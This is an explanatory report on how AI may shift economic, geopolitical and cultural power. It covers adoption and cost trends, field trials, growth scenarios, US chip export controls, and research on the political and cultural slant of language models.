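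"Using AI" can mean anything from asking a chatbot for a slogan to rebuilding a warehouse around it. In a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, the OECD found that under 10% used generative AI for work every day, although 60% to 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries used it at least occasionally. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, said most firms with AI had not reorganised their work around it, according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock*. A small firm that did reorganise could still overtake a large one that had only bought AI licences.

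### Why does AI spread so fast?

The price of using AI has fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

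These figures are for a fixed level of ability. A clinic that needs only what the best models could do two years ago pays almost nothing, but two law firms on opposite sides of a case that both want this month's best model still pay far more.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and adapt them, push prices down further. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023. Its 2024 estimate, which looked at tests one by one, was 5 to 22 months. The gap can also be larger than average on demanding work. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, with American ones and found that the best American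 model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks.

Smaller open-weight models don't need the expensive machines that large ones do. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports that Microsoft credits open-weight models with lowering costs and making local adaptation easier. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the spread of DeepSeek's free models across Africa partly to promotion and to partners such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

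Most people also needed no new equipment to use AI. The telephone and the electric motor required wires and machines in every building, while AI arrived on phones that people already owned, often inside apps they already used. Google's AI search mode has more than a billion monthly users. Some services work by text message, which reaches basic phones without an internet connection.

### What slows it down?

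People need electricity and internet access to use AI, so even a free AI tutor can't help a school that lacks them. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026).

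Language also affects how much people use AI. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for AI to learn from, use it less than their income and internet access would predict. In Japan, use has grown quickly since models became better at Japanese. On one general-knowledge test, GPT-3.5 scored about 50% in Japanese and 70% in English, while GPT-4o, released the following year, scored 80% and 89%. Use in Japan rose by 3.4 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, although Microsoft also credits national policies. Speakers of small languages may wait longer for similar improvements, since developers have less to gain from making them.

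Skills are harder to measure, but Microsoft's figures put the share of people with basic digital skills at 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South. Small firms in OECD countries report trouble finding money, skilled staff and clear legal advice. Among people aged 55 to 74 in OECD countries, 14% had used generative AI, and 43% saw no need for it. Iscenko and colleagues found that no single factor, including internet access, easily explains why some countries use AI more than others.

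### What happened in field trials?

Several field trials in Kenya, Nigeria and India tested more directly whether AI helps the people who adopt it, which usage figures can't show.

Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and interrupts only when it detects a possible mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed records from both groups found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt better afterwards, so the study does not show that the tool improved patients' health. OpenAI supplied the model and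 helped run the study, so independent replication would be useful.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper, reports a randomised trial of a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, while teachers guided them. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the control group, a large effect for six weeks. But the control group had no after-school lessons, so part of the gain may come from the extra hours and the teachers rather than Copilot. Students at every starting level benefited, but girls and students who were already doing well gained the most.

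For farmers, the most useful advice may be when to plant. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. An earlier trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana, which used an older forecasting method, suggests that such forecasts change farmers' decisions. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) found that farmers in the trial cultivated less land when the forecast was worse than they had expected and spent more on inputs when it was better.

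The trial most directly relevant to power tested AI advice for small businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) followed 640 Kenyan business owners for five months. The researchers randomly gave some of them a business mentor built on GPT-4, available on WhatsApp, and the others a standard business guide. On average the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did just over 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. In an exploratory analysis of the chat logs, the struggling owners appeared to have asked about harder problems.

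*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used data from 5,172 customer-support workers to study an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained most, and the best workers gained little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so it passed their methods on to everyone else.

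The two studies probably found different results because they looked at different tasks. A customer whose password has stopped working needs a known answer, and AI can give the same one to novice and expert support staff. A shop owner with falling sales gets several plausible suggestions and has to judge which suits the shop, find the money and carry it out. Most contests for power are more like the shop owner's problem than the customer's, and where good judgement separates the strong from the weak, AI advice may help the strong more.

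### Better off, but no stronger

AI helped patients at the Nairobi clinics without changing anyone's power. A patient who gets the right diagnosis doesn't take it from anybody else, so better diagnosis is worth having even if every clinic in the world achieves it.

The Nigerian result is different because exam scores also decide who gets scarce university places. If every applicant improves by 0.23 standard deviations, they all know more English, but the same people get in. If only some schools have the programme, their students learn just as much English and also take places from the others.

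Farmers have long faced this problem, which the American agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described in 1958 as a treadmill. The first farmers to adopt a better method produce more and sell at the old price. Once most farmers have adopted it, the larger harvest pushes the price down, and those who held back earn less than before. Consumers get cheaper food. Good monsoon forecasts could have the same effect on crops sold mainly in local markets, although farmers would still lose less seed to false starts of the rains.

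The effects found in Kenya would widen the gap between a stronger and a weaker shop if the owners were direct rivals. Suppose the stronger shop commits 60 units to winning customers and the weaker one 40. If AI advice raises the stronger shop's total by 15% and lowers the weaker shop's by 8%, they have 69 and 36.8 units. If customers divide in proportion to those units (m = 1), the stronger shop's share rises from 60% to 65%, even though both shops had the same free AI mentor.

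Equal access can still help the weaker side when AI supplies something the stronger side already had. Iscenko and colleagues found that government services and civic duties take up almost twenty times as large a share of AI conversations as of people's time. Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government questions came outside office hours. A tenant who gets a demand from a landlord at nine in the evening can now find out whether it is lawful. The landlord could always ask a solicitor, so the tenant gains more from this use of AI, though the landlord can also use AI to send 300 such demands in an afternoon.

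A weaker side isn't always one that deserves help, either, since cheap AI is also available to fraudsters and armed groups.

### Do the owners of AI keep most of the gain?

People who expect AI to help the weaker side can point to its falling price. Competition usually passes most of the benefit of a new technology on to its users. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, argues that poorer countries don't need large models or big data centres, because small, cheap tools adapted to local conditions can improve medical care, schooling and farming.

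The opposing view is that a few companies own the best models and the compute, so everyone else's gains depend on the terms those companies set. The World Bank itself warns that AI could concentrate market power and widen gaps between countries. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises governments to adopt AI without becoming more dependent on any single supplier. Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over half a century that ends before today's largest technology companies reached their present size.

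The gains from AI can spread widely while power stays concentrated. A company might keep 2% of the value its model creates and still have great leverage over a clinic chain that can't work without the model, because the company could raise its price, change it or withdraw it. That leverage depends on the chain's next-best option, and would be small if a free model a few months behind did nearly as well.

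How much the open-weight lag matters depends on the contest. A tutor, a clinic or a tenant can manage with last year's model, but a three-month lag may cause a bank to lose to hackers or a trading firm to lose to faster competitors. In contests like the last two, companies that can use their best models before selling them have an advantage that lower prices can't remove.

The fallback also depends on companies continuing to publish open-weight models. They do this by choice, usually to win customers or weaken a rival, and they could stop. They couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, so the weaker side would keep those, but it would fall further behind each month.

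## Could AI change which countries hold economic power?

Economic power is the part of a country's power that comes from its wealth. A rich country can open its market to a friend, close it to an opponent or outbid both for scarce goods. A country's share of world output is a rough measure of this power. Shares change slowly when countries grow at similar rates, so AI would shift them far only if it made some countries grow much faster than others. Some writers expect the country with the most advanced AI to pull ahead. Others expect the country that uses AI most widely to do so, and others think followers will copy the leader cheaply and keep up.

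### Does the leader pull away?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. Most economies had grown at a similar slow rate for centuries, until the industrialising countries began to grow faster than the rest. The Trump administration is pursuing American dominance in AI through deregulation, new infrastructure and technology exports.

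Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay whose author holds its conclusions lightly, explains how a lead might widen. If AI and robots could do all work, mental and physical, a country could spend its output on building more workers. Those workers would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. The essay describes this with the equation

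Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output. Suppose k is 0.002 and two countries start with 25 and 15 units of output. At first they grow at 5% and 3% a year. After 15 years they have 100 and 27 units, so the larger country has gone from 1.7 times the size of the smaller to 3.7 times. The equation can't hold forever, because it gives the larger country infinite output in year 20.

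Constant growth rates are easier to follow. The table starts with a country that has 25% of world output, roughly the American share.

| Leader's yearly growth | Rest of the world's yearly growth | Leader's share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 3% | 28% |
| 6.8% | 3% | 32% |
| 15% | 3% | 50% |
| 30% | 3% | 77% |
| 30% | 3% for three years, then 30% | 40% |

If the leader's economy grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%, the leader produces more than half of world output before the end of the fifth year and 77% after ten years. If the others reach 30% growth after three years, the leader's share stays at 40%, and after ten years the others produce nearly seven times their starting output instead of a third more. Suppose both sides then commit the same fraction of their output to a contest with m = 2, where the odds of winning are the square of the ratio of the two sides'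 resources. The leader would beat everyone else combined 92% of the time with a 77% share of world output, but only 31% of the time with a 40% share.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so a United States with 25% of world output could not outgrow a trading bloc of all other countries. Forethought concludes that the leader first needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

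### What would 30% growth require?

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) asks whether the world economy, which has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, could grow ten times faster, doubling every two to three years. Davidson's case, explained in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, is that growth sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years because extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, but AI would restore it if countries could build workers the way they build machines.

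Some arithmetic shows how demanding this is. If machines did all the work, and technology stood still, an economy would grow at

s × a − d

where s is the share of output it invests, a is the yearly output from each dollar of machinery and buildings, and d is the share of them that wears out each year. Rich countries now get roughly 33 cents a year from each dollar. With a quarter of output invested and 5% wearing out, growth would be about 3%. To reach 30%, each dollar would have to produce $1.40 a year, or 70 cents if the country invested half of everything it made. Better technology could raise those returns, but robots, factories and power stations would all need to earn back their cost within a year or so.

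Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, however fast other tasks become. For example, AI might design a power station in an afternoon, but builders normally allow concrete four weeks to reach its design strength. Suppose AI does 60% of the work in an economy at no cost, while people do the other 40%, which every product needs, at their old speed. Output can then rise to at most 2.5 times its original level. If that takes ten years, the economy grows by about 10% a year, and then the boost ends.

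Trade brings two further difficulties. If a country makes ten times as many goods for export, it has to lower their price to sell them all. Daron Acemoglu and Jaume Ventura argued in 2002 that this effect helps keep countries' shares of world income stable. No country is self-sufficient, either. If the United States cut itself off from trade, it would have to work out for itself how to build chip-printing machines like those of the Dutch company ASML. Forethought accepts that the loss would be large but replies that an economy doubling every year would soon make up for it.

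Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary by more than a factor of ten. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a 2023 estimate from the bank Goldman Sachs of 1.5 extra percentage points a year and one of 2.8 points from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled growth from 2025 to 2045 and found that AI agents could add 3.8 points. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the research behind the 30% figure useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods.

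The first two rows of the table add the Goldman Sachs and RAND figures to ordinary growth of 3%, on the generous assumption that no other country gains anything from AI. The leader's share of world output rises by three to seven points in ten years. Seven points is more than Germany's share, but far from domination. The larger shifts depend on automating physical work as thoroughly as mental work, and no country is close to that.

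### Does the country that uses AI most widely win?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says scholars of rising powers should ask which country most quickly spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every sector, through its whole economy. They usually ask which country led the new industries of its time, such as cotton or chemicals. A technology matters only once it reaches its potential users, as Ding explains in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, and electricity had potential users almost everywhere.

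He tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many mechanics who could build iron machinery and adapt it for other trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain after spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the third, Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to become the leading economy. But the United States trained more software engineers, used computers in more industries and kept its lead. On this account, colleges that train average engineers may matter more to a country than one brilliant laboratory.

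Recent comparisons of rich economies fit Ding's argument about how deeply businesses use a technology. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) discusses estimates in which the United States gains more from AI than other economies do. To explain this, it cites research by Alexander Bick and colleagues, who find that American investment in information and communications technology has been substantially higher than Europe's. The United States ranks only 21st in the share of people who use AI, which fits the argument less well, but counting people who have tried a chatbot is a poor way to measure how deeply businesses use AI.

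Three cases are a small sample, and the historian chooses how to describe each one. The earlier revolutions also took decades, which gave countries time to train engineers. An AI that can teach its users, or do the engineering itself, might make a large skilled workforce less of an advantage.

### Can followers catch up cheaply?

Copying usually costs less than inventing. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote in the 1950s and 1960s about the "advantages of backwardness", meaning that late industrialisers can adopt methods others have already paid to develop. Japan and China later grew far faster than the United States by doing this.

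Forethought regards copying as the best objection to its argument. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, built on American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by including in its announcement a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Physical production would also spread knowledge. If American AI companies compete to sell advice to German manufacturers, workers in Germany will build the new machines in existing factories there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block profitable sales by its own companies, which would be hard to reconcile with the White House's plan to lead through exports.

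A commenter on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted to the forum LessWrong argued that spying, leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If AI speeds up the leading country's research enough, copies of its work could be out of date before they are finished, so even a small country with a long enough head start might outgrow all the others. This argument assumes that the followers don't have similar AI to do the copying, and that nobody attacks or blockades the leader.

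### Who has the compute, the money and the models?

The United States is far ahead in what goes into AI and only slightly ahead in the quality of its best models.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | about $12 billion |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Best model's score on a public ranking, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |

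The compute shares come from customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and are based on where chips are located, regardless of who owns them. All other countries together have about 18%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips.

The American investment figure comes from MeriTalk, and the Chinese figure is calculated from a report in The Next Web (2026) that American private investment was 23 times as large. Neither figure includes government money, which matters more in China. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted the notable models, five of which came from South Korea. It also found that China leads in research publications, patents and installations of industrial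 robots.

The last row comes from Arena, a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The gap of 39 points is 2.7% of the score, and Stanford HAI describes the two countries' models as effectively level. On the usual reading of such scores, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. People mostly judge answers to everyday requests, so the gap may be larger on hard technical work.

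These numbers support the idea that catching up in building models is cheap, but they don't show that using those models at scale is. If AI systems come to do much of a country's work, compute will limit how many it can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which leaves them less money for chips.

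The United States and China both depend on others for AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips in American AI data centres. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply.

### What have the chip export controls done?

Since October 2022 the US government has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and has expanded the rules several times. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces the changes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

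In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain barred. The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity that American customers receive.

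Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese buyers, but neither company had shipped any. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, for the H200 and other chips of its generation. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to be allowed into the mainland, because Beijing also restricts imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why.

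Export controls bar Chinese chipmakers from some of the foreign machinery and memory they need, which has probably kept China's compute lower than it would otherwise be. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. Some of the gap would exist without the controls, since Chinese AI companies earn less and their own government limits what they can import.

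The controls have not stopped chips from reaching China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit) by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity could be a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwell chips.

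In November 2026 the US moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of computing power. Under a rule in force since 19 November, sellers need a licence to supply chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. By a rough calculation, the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

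Congress may go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machinery. None was yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

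Opponents of US export controls say that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, calls this the best argument left against them. The argument is more persuasive over ten years than over two, because Huawei is now short of memory and manufacturing capacity, and a protected market won't provide either. But steady demand gives Chinese suppliers a reason to develop both, and if they succeed, Washington will have lost its leverage as well as the sales.

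### Would poorer countries fall further behind?

In *The Global Impact of AI*, International Monetary Fund economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) model how AI might affect income gaps between countries. Their model of the world economy has several sectors and lets countries differ in how many jobs AI could affect, how prepared they are, and how easily they can get the data and technology. AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

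Much of this result reflects the kinds of work people do. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, according to BOOM's *IMF Flags AI as a New Driver of Global Inequality*. A chatbot could speed up fewer of a farm labourer's tasks than an accountant's. Exposure can also harm workers, since AI may replace the accountant. A model built on today's jobs also leaves out services that AI might bring to poor countries that lack them, such as specialist medical advice.

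The effect in a model of this kind may be small. Suppose AI raises average income by 4% in a country where it is $50,000 and by 2% in one where it is $1,000. Both countries are better off, but the richer one's average income rises from 50 times the poorer one's to about 51 times.

A delay in adopting AI leaves a country much further behind if the leader's growth accelerates. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* compares this to cyclists riding a fixed number of seconds apart, who spread out when the road turns downhill. A country that is always five years behind a leader growing 3% a year has 86% of the leader's income. If the leader grows 30% a year, the follower has only 27%. In the post's central scenario, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. That result depends on explosive growth, which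 most economists doubt, and on the delay staying the same even though countries would gain enormously by shortening it.

Poorer countries have on average been catching up with richer ones since 2000, and the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* warns that AI could interrupt this. The United Nations Development Programme gave a similar warning in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025).

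### What can middle powers do?

Countries such as Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and the members of the European Union have money or skills but can't match American or Chinese spending. Segal explains in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that they hope to gain an advantage in one part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing.

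A few countries already supply something that is hard to replace. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and Japan has Tokyo Electron, another maker of chip equipment. Their governments could in principle use this to bargain, but the companies also depend on American technology and customers. The Match Act would have US officials negotiate with allies over limits on sales to China and then impose the limits directly on foreign companies. ASML expects to make about 20% of its revenue in China this year, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a policy made in Washington.

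Other countries offer land and electricity for data centres. Hosting brings investment and perhaps priority access, but not control of the chips. The November rule requires licences for many shipments to the United Arab Emirates, Southeast Asia and Brazil (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It also prevents chip designers headquartered in Israel from qualifying for an easier route to manufacture. The United Arab Emirates and Israel face these restrictions despite their friendly relations with Washington.

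Middle powers would have more influence if they pooled their AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will own about 5% of the world's AI compute, China about 15%, and all other countries except the United States about 11%. Together, Europe and those other countries would have about as much as China. They would first have to agree on who pays, where the machines go and whose researchers use them first. Most of the chips would still come from an American company.

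The cheapest course is to follow Ding's advice and use other developers' models throughout the economy. A country can train engineers, help small firms reorganise, and keep the option of switching between American and Chinese models, including open-weight ones that it runs on its own machines. That option could narrow if the US government restricts Chinese open-weight models, as Chinese developers worry it will.

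Segal warns that middle powers may never catch up if advanced models keep needing huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. In that case, a country that had spent its whole budget on a national model would have a model worse than one it could have rented, while a country that had trained its people and modernised its firms could at least use the leader's AI, on whatever terms the leader offered.

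## Could AI change whose culture and ideas spread?

In 1990 the American political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" for a country's ability to get what it wants by attracting others instead of paying or threatening them. Governments pursue it with broadcasters, scholarships and language schools, and film studios and pop singers add to it without meaning to. It is hard to measure because it works before any dispute begins. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a new way to gain soft power. People ask them what happened in a war, how to word a wedding speech and whether a politician is honest, and the answers don't carry a broadcaster's logo.

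### How does a model pick up a culture?

Developers build a language model in stages, and a slant can enter at each of them. First the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, mostly from the web, so its answers follow what people write most often. If most weddings in that text have a white dress, most weddings the model describes will too. Developers then train the model towards answers that human raters or written guidelines favour, which brings in the tastes of the raters and guideline writers. Finally, developers add filters and instructions that block certain topics, sometimes because the law requires it.

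### Whose values do the answers resemble?

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, politics and tolerance since 1981, so researchers can put the same questions to a model and see whose answers it matches. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) put ten such questions to five of OpenAI's GPT models. People's answers to these questions place 107 countries and territories on a map with two axes, one running from survival to self-expression values (such as tolerance of diversity) and the other from traditional to secular values. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and farthest from Jordan, so its slant is better described as Western than American.

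The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. The table shows the distance on the map between GPT-4o's answers and the real ones.

| Country or territory | Distance by default | Distance when told to answer as a local |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average | 2.42 | 1.57 |

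Naming the country improved the answers for 71% of places, with a very large gain for Jordan, but made them much worse for Finland. Users also won't think to change the default unless they know it is foreign.

Models built in China also answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, asked ten Chinese and ten American models whether 19 acts, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. They scored how similar the answers were to those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American survey respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average the models scored 0.30 higher for similarity to Americans than to Chinese people, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking the questions in the respondents' language raised the similarity score by about 0.04, as did giving the model their nationality. A likely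 reason the Chinese and American models differ so little is that their developers train on much of the same English web text.

Other tests give conflicting results on whether Chinese models reflect Chinese values. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used statements from debates instead of survey questions and reports that two Chinese models, taken together, closely reflected Chinese values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from 63 demographic groups. None of the three did best on its home country, and the Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents. That model was about a third the size of the other two, which may account for some of its errors.

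Newer models from different countries also seem to portray the world similarly. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested where recent models, including GPT-5.5, place 40 countries on the values map. The average errors of GPT, Claude and Gemini along an axis differed from one another by at most 0.04 units. Those of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, differed from Claude's and Gemini's by 0.05 to 0.13 units.

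### Do models take their government's side?

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, and small changes in wording can change its replies. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural test. In late 2024, the researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages, then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Both the language of the question and the model's country of origin affected the ratings. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese did the same for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

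Models from the same country differed as well. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured people associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's was friendlier to the United States and Europe than Baidu's. So a country that exports several models can spread more than one political outlook. Buyl and colleagues could not tell which of the developers' choices had caused the differences.

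Chinese law is one likely reason that Chinese AI models refuse some political questions and answer others falsely. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The other five models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist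 known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that the rules caused the refusals, but two of their checks support that explanation. The gap in refusals between Chinese and other models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, and it was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English prompts within the same model. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the rules took effect.

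Taken together, these studies suggest that a Chinese model may sound Western on divorce and still follow Beijing on Hong Kong.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence AI models it has no power to regulate if its own writing makes up a large part of their training data. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this in six studies, five of them about China. The researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department or published on a party study app. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only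 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were copies elsewhere, so a developer could not remove them just by blocking official sites.

The team then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 of the scripted articles. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, this version gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Commercial models showed the expected pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in both languages, human judges who didn't know which was which found the Chinese version friendlier to China's government 75% of the time.

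The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the country's main language than in English. This is only a correlation, and a free press may also make text in a country's language more critical of the government than English text is. But the finding matches the Chinese experiments, which is the main reason to take it seriously.

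Those audits used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the team, reports on his website that the main results hold for current models. Across 38 countries, the less free a country's press, the more pro-government the answers (a correlation of −0.89). Every current model he tested is still friendlier to China's leaders in Chinese, though DeepSeek V4 Pro is strongly favourable in both languages. This replication has not been peer-reviewed, and it relies partly on AI models as judges.

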